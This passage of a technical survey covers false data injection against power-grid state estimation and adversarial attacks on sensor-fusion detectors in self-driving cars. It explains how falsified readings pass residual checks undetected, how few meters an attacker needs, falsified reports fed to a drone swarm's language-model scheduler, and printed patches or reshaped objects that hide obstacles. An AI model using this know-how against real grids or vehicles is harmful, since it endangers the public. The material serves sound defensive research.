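Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses a = Hc for some list c. The readings become

z + a = Hx + e + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings that the meters would report if the true state were x + c. The estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

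The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not help. Any threshold that accepts the original readings also accepts the false ones. The attacker can make the error c as large as they like.

A small example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, whose true values are 1.0 and 0.4. Three equally accurate, noise-free meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

| Attack | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate | Length of residual |
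|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0 |
| Raise meter 1 by 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (1.133, 0.467) | 0.115 |
| Raise meters 1 and 3 by 0.2 each | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (1.2, 0.4) | 0 |

If the attacker raises only meter 1, the best fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, leaving residuals of 0.067, −0.067 and −0.067. The system can detect the attack but cannot identify the false meter, because all three residuals are the same size. If the attacker raises meters 1 and 3 by 0.2 each, the readings agree perfectly on a false state, with c = (0.2, 0) and Hc = (0.2, 0, 0.2).

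Honest readings in this example have to satisfy only one equation, meter 1 − meter 2 = meter 3. In general there are p − n such equations. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than p − n meters, no matter which ones, can always satisfy all the equations with false readings. In the example, any two meters are enough.

### Four meters out of 1,122

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids, from one with 9 buses and 27 meters to one with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. The largest grid has 299 state variables, so the general result guarantees a hidden attack only to an attacker who controls at least 824 meters. If the attacker could choose which meters to control, four were enough to introduce some hidden error in any of the five grids, and an ordinary computer of the time found them in about a tenth of a second or less.

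The number is small because each meter's reading depends on only a few buses. If a single line connects a bus to the rest of the grid, a false angle at that bus changes only four readings: the power at each end of the line, and the power entering the grid at the bus and at its neighbour. An attacker who falsifies these four readings consistently does not need to change the other 1,118, because they do not depend on that angle.

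An attacker with a particular target needs more meters. In the 300-bus grid, at most 27 meters were enough to shift any one chosen angle by a chosen amount, and 55 to 140 were enough for ten chosen angles. An attacker limited to a random set of meters needed 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. Larger grids were easier to attack with a random set. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could introduce some hidden error in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but about 10% on the 118-bus grid.

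### What the attacker has to know

The attack requires knowledge of H and control of the right meters. In the journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) described several practical obstacles. H depends on the grid's configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators take part in most decisions and may notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids. In the 2009 version, they had called the attacks "practical and easy to launch" for someone who met the two requirements, but in 2011 they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats".

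Later work showed that an attacker does not need to know the matrix H, only the patterns in which honest readings vary together, which recorded readings contain. Lakshminarayana, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids*, studied an attacker who can read all the measurements but knows nothing else about the grid. Standard statistical methods recover the patterns well only from a long recording. For the 118-bus grid, with 490 meters and one useful set of readings per minute, they estimate that a sufficient recording would take about 80 hours, and the grid's layout may change before then.

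Their own method uses only the patterns that a shorter recording reveals reliably. This makes the attack more likely to pass the test but leaves fewer false states to choose from, so the attacker may need to control more meters. Keeping the grid's layout secret therefore delays an attacker and makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can record the readings for long enough doesn't need to know the layout.

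### Protecting enough meters to determine the state

The most direct defence is to make some meters impossible to falsify. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that, to detect these attacks, it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of "basic measurements", meaning n meters whose readings together are enough to determine the state.

The proof follows from a = Hc. A hidden attack must leave every protected reading unchanged, so the entries of Hc for the protected meters must be zero. If those meters determine the state, only c = 0 meets this condition, and no hidden attack exists. If they do not, some nonzero c does, and the attacker can introduce that error by falsifying only unprotected meters. In the three-meter example, protecting meters 1 and 2 means the attacker can change only meter 3, which always produces a residual.

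This defence needs 299 protected meters in the 300-bus grid, about 27% of the total. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) judges that for a grid with several thousand buses, full protection is likely to exceed any practical security budget. Several cheaper options protect only part of the state:

- *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for a set of meters that protects a chosen group of state variables, such as the angles around an important power station.
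- *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) adds protection step by step with a fast algorithm that picks the most useful measurement each time. A similar algorithm chooses where to install secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

### Counting the meters a hidden attack needs

The security index of a meter j is the smallest number of meters that an attacker must falsify to change meter j's reading without detection. In symbols, it is the minimum number of non-zero entries in Hc over all c for which entry j is non-zero. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) recommends the index as a guide to where protection will help most when an operator cannot protect everything.

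A meter with an index of 1 has no other meter to check it, so an attacker can change it freely. Each meter in the three-meter example has an index of 2. According to *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012), operators cannot find all the vulnerable meters from the hat matrix, a standard table of how much each reading contributes to each estimate. The index also depends on where the meters are. In *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, the smallest hidden attack on the 14-bus grid requires changing two meters, while in the work of Liu and colleagues, who assumed meters on every bus and line, it requires changing four.

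Lee and colleagues proved that the lowest index of any meter links these attacks to sparse observability. This index equals d in the comparison with error-correcting codes. Since four meters are enough for a hidden attack on the 300-bus grid, operators can guarantee detection of at most three false meters and correction of at most one. If all 1,122 meters measured the same quantity, a majority vote could correct 560. The total number of channels is therefore a poor measure of robustness when each channel overlaps with only a few others.

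### Changing the grid to invalidate the attacker's model

Another defence makes H unpredictable. Some transmission lines carry devices that can adjust the line's reactance, which affects how much power flows for a given difference in angle. The operator can use these devices to change H from time to time, so that an attack based on the old H is no longer consistent with the new one. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes this approach and measures its effectiveness by how well it exposes attacks based on outdated knowledge.

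Not every change exposes an attack. Suppose the operator in the three-meter example adjusts the line so that meter 3 reads 1.1 times the difference between x₁ and x₂. An attacker who still raises meters 1 and 3 by 0.2 each now leaves a residual of about 0.011, a tenth of the residual from raising meter 1 alone, and ordinary noise could hide it. An attacker who raises meters 1 and 2 by 0.2 each leaves no residual at all, because the difference between x₁ and x₂ stays the same. Changing the line's reactance also fails to expose the four-meter attack on a bus with a single line. All four readings depend on that reactance in the same proportion, so the old false amounts still fit the new model and correspond to a slightly different angle.

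Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found that randomly chosen changes cannot guarantee detection. They derived criteria for choosing effective changes, but such changes can noticeably raise the cost of running the grid. The operator must also make new changes before an attacker can learn the new H from recorded readings.

### Why nonlinear models do not remove the problem

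In the more accurate AC model, power flows depend on products of voltages and on the sines and cosines of angle differences, rather than being proportional to the angle differences. The readings are therefore z = h(x) + e for a nonlinear function h. Some attacks designed for a linear model would leave a residual under this model, but an attacker can correct for the difference between the two models.

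Suppose meter 3 in the example reads the sine of x₁ − x₂. Its true reading is sin 0.6 = 0.565. To make x₁ appear to be 1.2, the attacker must raise the reading to sin 0.8 = 0.717, an increase of 0.153 instead of 0.2. The required increase now depends on the current state, which makes the attack harder to calculate, but the false readings still agree perfectly.

Xiao and Weng (2026) explain in general terms why false data can pass a residual test, in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. The noise-free readings that the grid's possible states could produce form a curved surface, which they call the measurement manifold. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from this surface. An attack that moves the readings along the surface does not increase that distance, so a residual test cannot distinguish it from a real change in the grid.

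The researchers trained a neural network on recorded readings to test whether an attacker could produce false data that passes the checks without knowing the properties of the lines. They built in the general form of the power flow equations, which is the same for every grid, and let the network learn the rest. They simulated 1,440 sets of readings for each of six test grids with 14 to 200 buses, using realistic demand patterns from Pittsburgh and 2% noise. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of genuine readings would exceed it.

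With a shift of standard size, 95.1% of the false readings passed the test, compared with 97.0% for a shift one-tenth as large and 92.4% for one three times as large. Even the largest shift set off the alarm only 7.6% of the time, not much more often than genuine readings did. A second detector, trained on data to recognize normal readings, missed between 94.6% and 98.4% of the false readings.

The main tests assume an attacker who can read and change every meter. On the 14-bus grid, the success rate fell gradually as the attacker could change fewer meters, then sharply below a certain number. Less training data also made the attacks easier to detect. Better data or more access would let an attacker imitate the grid more closely. A more sensitive residual test would not stop a perfect imitation, and Xiao and Weng conclude that operators need additional checks of a different kind.

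### How large a hidden error can be

Residual tests still limit attackers who lack the meters for a perfect attack. Liu and colleagues proved in 2011 that there are only two cases. If the compromised meters allow some attack of the form a = Hc, the hidden error has no upper limit. If they do not, every false reading leaves some residual, and the attacker can only use the tolerance that the system allows for noise. The largest hidden error is then

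τₐ √λ

where τₐ is the part of the alarm threshold that honest noise has not already used up, and λ measures how strongly the compromised meters affect the estimate compared with the residual.

Suppose the attacker in the three-meter example controls only meter 1 and the alarm sounds at a residual of 0.05. The attacker can raise its reading by at most 0.087 without setting off the alarm, which shifts the estimate of x₁ by 0.058 and that of x₂ by 0.029. An attacker who also controls meter 3 can shift the estimate of x₁ by any amount undetected.

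The limit can vary greatly within one grid. In a simulation of the 300-bus grid with 10% of the meters compromised at random, the average limit was 2 or less for about 90% of the state variables but as high as 8.5 for a few. The exact values depend on a threshold that Liu and colleagues chose for illustration, but the spread shows that a single figure for the whole grid would hide its weakest points.

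### Independent predictions in a drone swarm

A system can also compare reports with predictions from information that the attacker cannot change, which then work like protected meters. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to calculate how much an attacker can falsify without being detected. In its simulation, three drones collect data from 20 sensors on the ground. A language model reads a report on each sensor and decides which sensors the drones should visit. The report lists the sensor's backlog of unsent data packets, its remaining energy and the path loss (how much its radio signal weakens on the way to the drone). The attacker controls the software that writes the reports and multiplies or divides the numbers by a factor, so that the drones neglect the sensors that most need a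 visit.

The simplest check rejects physically impossible values. Given the drones' height and the size of the area, the path loss must lie between about 73 and 97 decibels. With only this check in place, the attacker could stay within the permitted ranges and still cause as much damage as in an undefended system.

The next check predicts the path loss from the planned flight paths and the known positions of the sensors, without using the reports. Radio measurements in the simulation have a typical error of 0.5 decibels, and the system rejects a report that differs from the prediction by more than 1.88 decibels. From this, Homaei and colleagues calculated that the system would detect any factor of 1.026 or more, and the simulation confirmed it. Below that, the range check already limits the factor to about 1.02 on average, so an undetected attacker can change the path loss by up to roughly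 1.4 decibels. The original attack used a factor of 3.

The system has no independent prediction of the backlog, but after a drone's visit it can compare the drop in the reported backlog with the number of packets collected. If the drone collects 24 packets, the reported backlog should fall by 24, minus at most 4 new arrivals. If an attacker triples the reported backlog, it falls by about 72, which is impossible when only 24 packets were collected. This check rejects any inflation factor above 1.2.

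These limits depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker cannot change the flight paths, the sensor positions or the drones' own records of what they collected. An attacker who could falsify those records could make a false backlog look consistent.
- The system knows the noise level and the maximum number of new packets.
- The predictions are accurate. By the authors' calculation, a typical prediction error of 1 decibel would raise the undetectable change from about 1.7 to 3.9 decibels, and an error of 4 decibels would raise it to 14.

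In the small simulated area, the range check would limit the attacker to changes of about 1.4 decibels even if the predictions were poor. In an area two kilometres across, it would allow changes of up to 48 decibels, so the protection would depend almost entirely on the predictions.

A limit on false reports does not directly limit the damage, because a small change can alter a decision. Without the defense, the attack roughly tripled the number of lost packets. An adaptive attacker who stayed within the limits and tested each false report on a copy of the language model raised losses by only 8% on average. But in two of the 30 simulated missions, this attacker caused about 50 more lost packets than an attacker without the copy. A normal mission lost about 40 packets in total.

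Detection could make the outcome worse. When the system rejected a report, it used the last accepted one instead, which became more outdated as the attack continued. The attacker lost almost all control of the schedule, but losses rose from about three times the normal level to more than five times. Switching to a simple scheduler that ignored the suspect reports reduced them to about twice the normal level. Homaei and colleagues suggest replacing a rejected path loss with the predicted value, but have not tested this.

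## Experiments: attacking one sensor of a trained fusion model

Residual tests, votes and medians are explicit rules for handling conflicting channels. The neural networks that detect objects for self-driving cars often have no such rule. Engineers train one network on data from several sensors, and the weights it learns determine how it combines them. Researchers therefore have to attack trained models to find out whether true channels outweigh a false one, for example when the camera data is false and the LiDAR data is true.

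Comparing the attacked fusion model with a model that has only the attacked sensor shows whether the extra sensors helped at all, and comparing it with a model that has only the untouched sensors shows whether the correct data outweighed the false data. Most of the experiments measure average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this score over several types of object.

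### How a false channel spreads through shared features

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explain the spread with a very small network. The camera part produces two features, a₁ and a₂, and the LiDAR part produces three, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The network then calculates each fused feature as a weighted sum:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If an attack on the image changes a₁ by Δ, the fused feature becomes cᵢ + wᵢ₁Δ. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight on a₁ is now wrong, although the LiDAR features are intact. The later layers receive only the fused features, so they cannot use the LiDAR features separately. The damage depends on the weights, and a network with zero weight on a₁ would be immune to this attack. Real fusion models are nonlinear and have millions of weights, but a disturbance can spread through them in the same way.

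### Why clean data gives no reason to cross-check

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show that ordinary training does not determine how a model divides its trust between sensors. In a simplified version of their example, two sensors measure the same distance, and a linear model estimates it as

g₁ × (camera reading) + g₂ × (LiDAR reading), with g₁ + g₂ = 1.

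On clean, noise-free data both readings are equal, so every such pair of weights, whether 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5, gives a perfect answer and zero training error. The weights affect the estimate only when the readings differ. If a van is 40 metres away and an attacker makes the camera report 80, the estimate is wrong by 36 metres with a camera weight of 0.9, by 20 metres with 0.5 and by 4 metres with 0.1. But a low camera weight means a high LiDAR weight, so the last model would be wrong by 36 metres if the attacker made the LiDAR report 80 instead.

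A linear model cannot ignore a reading for disagreeing with the others, whatever its weights. A deep network could learn to do this, but the only conflicts in clean training data come from ordinary noise and faults, so learning it would hardly improve the network's training score.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, suggest that a network tends to rely on one modality and learns too little from the rest. They measured how much accuracy a model gains from adding a second modality to the first, and found an imbalance between modalities in several tasks and network designs.

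Kim and Ghosh also tested a real camera–LiDAR detector on KITTI, a public driving dataset. For the easiest cars to detect, average precision was 0.764 on clean data. Random noise in one sensor lowered it to 0.474 in the worse of the two cases. They then retrained the detector on clean data mixed with data that had noise in one sensor at a time, each time correcting it for whichever sensor's noise caused the larger error. This raised the score under noise to 0.717 and left the clean score almost unchanged at 0.763. The other sensor therefore already contained much of the missing information, but the original training had not led the model to use it. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

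### One attacked channel can overcome two clean ones

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experiments with deliberate attacks on one source. Their attack calculates how each input value affects the model's loss, changes the values slightly to increase the loss, and repeats these steps while keeping the total change small. It requires full knowledge of the model. Each model had three channels, so the clean channels outnumbered the attacked one two to one.

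On KITTI, the channels were a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map calculated from a pair of camera images (stereo). The table gives average precision for cars.

| Attacked channel | Standard fusion | Model with only the two clean channels | Fusion with their defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | – | 0.906 |
| Camera image | 0.143 | 0.904 | 0.851 |
| LiDAR depth map | 0.016 | 0.932 | 0.878 |
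| Stereo depth map | 0.036 | 0.928 | 0.898 |

The two clean channels were enough to detect cars about as well as all three, yet the standard model failed almost completely when the third was attacked. In a second task, recognising actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound, accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.0% whichever channel the attacker chose. In a third task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, accuracy fell from 79.8% to between 39.5% and 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

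Averaging the outputs of three separately trained models did not help either, because one false input can move an average by any amount, which it cannot do to a median. Attacks designed against a model with one channel also worked on the fusion model, so the attacker did not need to know how the fusion model combined its channels.

These attacks changed the stored data rather than the physical world. Altering only one channel is also somewhat artificial on KITTI, because a real object that disturbs the camera image might also disturb the stereo depth map.

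### Training a model to find the odd channel out

The defence adds a small network that takes the features of all three channels and estimates the probability that each channel is false and the probability that all three are clean. The model also combines the features in four ways, three that each leave out a different channel and one that uses them all. The estimated probabilities determine how much each combination contributes to the result. If the small network assigns a probability of 1 to the LiDAR being false, the model uses only the other two channels.

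Yang, Lin and colleagues trained these added parts on attacked examples, and they designed the attacks against the complete model, including its defence. They left the networks that process each sensor unchanged, so on KITTI they retrained only about 3.3% of the model's parameters. This brought the results close to those of the two clean channels alone. On clean data, the result for cars fell slightly, from 0.935 to 0.906.

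The defence works better when the channels overlap more. On KITTI, where all three channels show the positions and shapes of the same objects, the small network chose the right one of the four possibilities in 93.5 to 98.2% of cases, compared with 66.8 to 88.6% on the kitchen videos. A sound and a movement often reveal different things about an action, so a mismatch between them is weaker evidence of an attack. Accuracy under attack was also lower on the kitchen videos, at 16.8 to 22.1%, compared with 21.9 to 25.6% for models that used only the two clean channels.

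The experiments cover only the case where one of three channels is false, so the other two can still identify it. An object that fools several sensors at once might leave no single channel that disagrees with the rest.

### Fusion compared with a single sensor

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary fusion. They built four detectors on the same base network and tested them on 202 frames from Waymo's public driving data. On clean data, mAP was 0.322 for the camera alone, 0.238 for LiDAR alone, 0.361 for early fusion and 0.350 for a model that joined learned features. The attacks changed the image or the LiDAR cloud, either entirely or only in the parts that showed cars.

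Both fusion models were usually more accurate under attack than the detector that used only the attacked sensor. The advantage was largest for early fusion under attacks on the whole image and for both fusion models under attacks on LiDAR. Early fusion was much more robust than feature-level fusion to attacks on the whole image and about as robust to the other attacks. Feature-level fusion processes the sensors separately for longer, but that alone gave no protection because neither design compared the sensors' results.

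Yang, Lin and colleagues found no significant advantage over a single channel in their driving and kitchen tasks. Attack strength may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues tested a range of strengths, and the strongest attacks on the whole image defeated all their models. When an attack reduces every model's performance to nearly zero, we can't tell which models would have withstood a weaker one.

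### Adversarial training can weaken the other sensor

Adversarial training means adding attacked examples, with correct labels, to the training data. It is the usual way to make image models more robust, but Wang and colleagues found that it often made fusion models worse.

Training the early-fusion model on attacks against the whole image reduced its clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to the same kind of attack, except at strengths where every model did badly, and much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually made the models less robust to camera attacks, but to a smaller extent.

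The equation g₁ + g₂ = 1 may explain this effect on the other sensor, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. If training reduces the weight on camera information, the weight on LiDAR must rise, so a false LiDAR reading does more harm. This does not explain why robustness to camera attacks also fell. Wang and colleagues attribute that to a form of overfitting, in which training against an unrealistically powerful attacker makes a model's predictions too cautious. One such model drew boxes far larger than the cars they were meant to outline.

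Training on attacks that changed only the parts showing cars did less harm. Training on attacks against both sensors at once reduced the side effects but improved robustness only slightly, and not in every case. All the models trained this way were less robust than the originals to LiDAR attacks on the cars themselves. The odd-channel defence reduced performance on clean data much less, perhaps because it changed only how the model combined the sensor networks, not the networks themselves.

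### Camera patches that defeat camera–LiDAR detectors

Detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. For one such model, BEVFusion-PKU, Cheng and colleagues list an mAP of 0.649 for a LiDAR-only version, 0.227 for a camera-only version and 0.679 for both. They also found that random noise in the images harmed fusion models less than random noise in the LiDAR data. Although these results made the camera seem a poor target, the team attacked it because printing a pattern is much cheaper than interfering with laser pulses.

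The attacker in these experiments knows the whole model and can optimise a printed patch against it. In one experiment, the patch lay on the road in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. It was designed on the first 245 frames of the scene and tested on the next 245, in which other road users had moved.

The patch cut the mAP of BEVFusion-PKU from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of a similar model, BEVFusion-MIT, from 0.886 to 0.553. The mAP of the other four fusion models changed by no more than 1.4%. The patch also had little effect on a camera-only detector, whose mAP fell from 0.519 to 0.514. Under attack, BEVFusion-PKU was therefore less accurate than the camera-only detector, even though its LiDAR data were correct.

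Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the network that processes the camera images. The two vulnerable models used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a patch on the road could affect the detection of a pedestrian some distance away, and fusion did not prevent this. Most of the other models used networks that work mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with an image network of that kind, the regions most sensitive to disturbance shrank towards the objects.

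A patch attached to a vehicle defeated all six fusion models. The vehicle's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, while the detection of other objects barely changed. With the camera-only detector, the score fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The score thus dropped by 79% with LiDAR and 90% without it, so LiDAR reduced the effect of the attack on the camera but did not prevent it.

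In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians near a printed road patch and inserted the photographs into 30 frames of recorded data, with matching LiDAR. The patch reduced the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test a moving car, so the experiment does not show how often such a patch would cause an accident.

### Five camera–radar models in 2026

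In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied two object detectors (CRN and RADIANT) and three models that estimate the distance to every point in an image. They applied eight disturbances to the camera (seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion) and three to the radar (false distances, added points and missing points). They disturbed the camera or the radar, but never both at once, and did not adapt the disturbances to the models.

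The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with the largest radar distance error (200%). It reports a precision score for detectors (higher is better) and an average error for distance estimators (lower is better).

| Model | Output | Camera blur | False radar distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | Objects | 0.473 → 0.354 (−25%) | 0.575 → 0.530 (−8%) |
| RADIANT | Objects | 0.363 → 0.272 (−25%) | 0.380 → 0.365 (−4%) |
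| RC-PDA | Distances | 0.831 → 2.282 (+175%) | 0.884 → 1.069 (+21%) |
| Cam&mmWave | Distances | 2.037 → 10.421 (+412%) | 2.037 → 2.307 (+13%) |
| DORN | Distances | 2.384 → 10.325 (+333%) | 2.258 → 2.637 (+17%) |

Most of the models have different clean scores in the two tests, so the percentages are easier to compare than the scores. CRN's clean score in the radar test equals the one that *CRN* (2023), the paper that introduced the detector, gives for a version with a larger image network, so Zhou and colleagues may have used different versions in the two tests.

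The camera figures probably understate the damage to the detectors, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six around the vehicle. At full strength, five kinds of blur all left CRN with a score between 0.352 and 0.355, probably because the front image had become useless and the remaining score came mostly from objects in the other five views. If so, the loss within the front view was much larger than 25%.

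### Why the camera dominates

*CRN* reports that its detector's average precision for cars fell from 0.688 with all sensors working to 0.438 without radar and to 0.128 without cameras. A separate detector that used only radar scored 0.306 on the same data. By this measure, CRN without cameras extracted less than half of the usable information in the radar data.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the dependence to the form of the data and the design of the models. A camera image covers the scene densely, while the radar in their dataset returns relatively few points. Detectors commonly use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give less weight to low-confidence radar points. Many false radar points therefore never affect the result.

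The same design can prevent true radar readings from correcting a false image. If blur removes a van from the list of proposed objects, the van's radar echo matches nothing and the model discards the echo. Robustness to false radar readings and vulnerability to false camera images may therefore have the same cause. The distance estimators use radar readings more directly, and false radar distances affected them more.

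The dominant modality depends on the combination of sensors. *Fusion Is Not Enough* found that camera–LiDAR models depend more on LiDAR. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called DejaVu in which delaying otherwise accurate LiDAR readings by one frame reduced 3D detection precision by 88.5%. Relying on LiDAR alone would not solve the problem, since Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent LiDAR-only detectors are as vulnerable to attack as older ones.

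Training can somewhat reduce the dependence on one sensor. *CramNet* (2022) describes a camera–radar detector trained with a 20% probability of discarding all the features of one sensor, so that it can work with either sensor alone. This prepares the detector for a missing sensor, which is easier to handle than one that gives false data.

### What fixed disturbances cannot show

An optimising attacker searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular model. Zhou and colleagues applied changes that they had chosen in advance. If δ₀ is one such change and the attacker may choose any δ from a set that includes it, then

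max L(x + δ, y) ≥ L(x + δ₀, y).

An attacker can therefore cause at least as much loss as a fixed disturbance does. A simple blur of the camera image already causes large errors, which is enough to establish a serious weakness. A better-chosen change to the radar data might do far more harm than those tested, so the radar results don't establish robustness.

Fusion models can be much less robust to attacks than to random noise. In tests with random noise, the camera seemed to matter little in camera–LiDAR models, but an optimised patch more than halved the mAP of one of them. Yang, Lin and colleagues also adapted Kim and Ghosh's noise-handling method to their own model and retrained it on disturbed data. Their attacks reduced its average precision for cars to between 0.04 and 0.09.

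Some of the radar disturbances in the 2026 study were clearly not the worst possible. Adding 10% more false points raised CRN's score from 0.575 to 0.582 and RADIANT's from 0.380 to 0.386. An attacker could instead place points where the model would match them to an object, and might not need access to the model's internals to do so. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a method that designs misleading objects using only the confidence scores that detectors return.

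Small losses under radar attack may also mean that a model makes little use of radar. A model that made no use of it would lose nothing under such attacks, but its radar would offer no protection if the camera failed. Removing the sensor entirely distinguishes low use from real robustness. For CRN, removing all radar reduced precision for cars by 36%, while removing 70% of the radar points in the tests by Zhou and colleagues reduced mAP by only 3%. The versions and measures differ, but CRN clearly uses its radar. The remaining 30% of points probably contained enough information, so an attacker who controlled all the points could do more damage than these tests suggest. There are no comparable figures for the other four models.

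### Whether fusion helps or inherits its weakest channel

A result by Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, helps to reconcile the two interpretations. It applies to models that add up evidence from two channels. Let m₁ and m₂ be the evidence that each channel contributes to the correct answer over its closest rival, and let s₁ be the most that one unit of disturbance in channel 1 can reduce m₁. Leaving out a constant term, an attack on channel 1 cannot change the answer unless its size is at least

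(m₁ + m₂) / s₁.

Suppose the camera contributes 2, LiDAR contributes 3, and s₁ is 1. A camera-only model could fail at a disturbance of 2, but the fusion model is safe up to 5. Above 5 it can fail even though the LiDAR evidence is still correct, because nothing limits how much the camera can change the total. If the model gives the camera twice as much weight, the camera contributes 4, s₁ becomes 2, and the safe limit drops to 7/2 = 3.5. Relying more on a channel thus makes it a better target. In experiments with videos and their sound, attacks on the sound did more harm than attacks on the images, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to improve robustness.

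Comparisons with models that use only the attacked sensor support the view that fusion helps. Wang and colleagues found that fusion had an advantage in most of their tests, and LiDAR slightly reduced the effect of the patch on a vehicle. These results fit the formula, in which the true channel increases the disturbance an attacker needs.

Comparisons with models that use only the clean channels support the less favourable view. On KITTI, a model using two clean channels reached over 90% average precision, while the three-channel model fell below 15%. CRN without cameras did worse than a detector built for radar. In both cases, the fusion model failed to use the information it needed from its clean channels.

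The outcome of an attack depends on how sensitive each sensor's network is, how much weight the fusion model gives it, and whether anything limits its influence. It is therefore inexact to say that a fusion model "inherits its weakest channel". Four of the six camera–LiDAR models withstood the road patch, whereas BEVFusion-PKU did worse than a camera-only detector with a different image network.

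The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary fusion can make an attack harder but does not reliably let true channels overrule a false one. The odd-channel defence came much closer to doing so when one of three channels was false. For camera–radar models, Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the distance estimates from the two sensors and reducing the weight of the less reliable sensor. To settle conflicts, they suggest also comparing each estimate with a prediction from earlier frames. They have not yet tested this design.

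## Experiments: attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

A defence that looks for the odd sensor out works only if the sensors disagree. An attacker can avoid disagreement by placing a physical object that misleads several sensors at once, or by sending each sensor a false signal that matches the others in time and place. The attacker can also falsify a single sensor's data, but only where the other sensors have no data that would contradict it. Researchers have tried all three attacks on the perception software of self-driving cars, mostly with recorded or simulated data.

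### One object in view of several sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, questioned the common assumption that an attacker cannot reach every sensor at once. They altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that the car's software no longer recognised an obstacle. An object's shape affects both sensors because it determines where the laser pulses bounce back and how light falls on the surface, whereas a sticker changes the camera image but hardly affects LiDAR.

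They attacked software from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion, with one network for each sensor and fixed rules for combining their lists of objects. The attack searches for a shape s that minimises

c_camera(s) + c_LiDAR(s),

where each c is one network's confidence that it sees an object. If neither network reports the cone, no rule for combining their lists can bring it back. Cao and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object.

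| Test | Sensor data | Result with the altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded KITTI scenes | Camera and LiDAR, object added digitally | Both networks missed it in 91 to 100% of scenes |
| Full-size cube on a road | Real LiDAR only | LiDAR network missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone in a laboratory | Real camera and LiDAR | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
| 100 simulated drives | Simulated camera and LiDAR | The car hit it every time |

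In the KITTI scenes, random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of cases, so the effect came from the optimised shape. The software missed some unaltered objects, including the cube in 15 of 99 frames and the small cone at one of the 20 positions. The attacker had full knowledge of the networks, but objects designed against one pair also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. The team lost access to its test car early in the project and never tested a full-size object with both sensors. None of the fusion systems included radar.

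No sensor in this attack gives a false reading, and the raw data still contain the cone, so a better network could find it. Simple defences were only partly effective. Smoothing the input lowered the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66%, and retraining a camera network on altered objects lowered the rate for a bench to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not redesign the attack to get around either defence.

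Three years later, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car from camera, LiDAR and radar by placing two small boards near it, with a total area of about a quarter of a square metre. The boards' position mainly affects the LiDAR network, their colours affect the camera network, and their angle determines how much of the radar signal they deflect away from the receiver. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold to avoid reporting background noise as objects, so the attacker only has to weaken the car's echo below that threshold.

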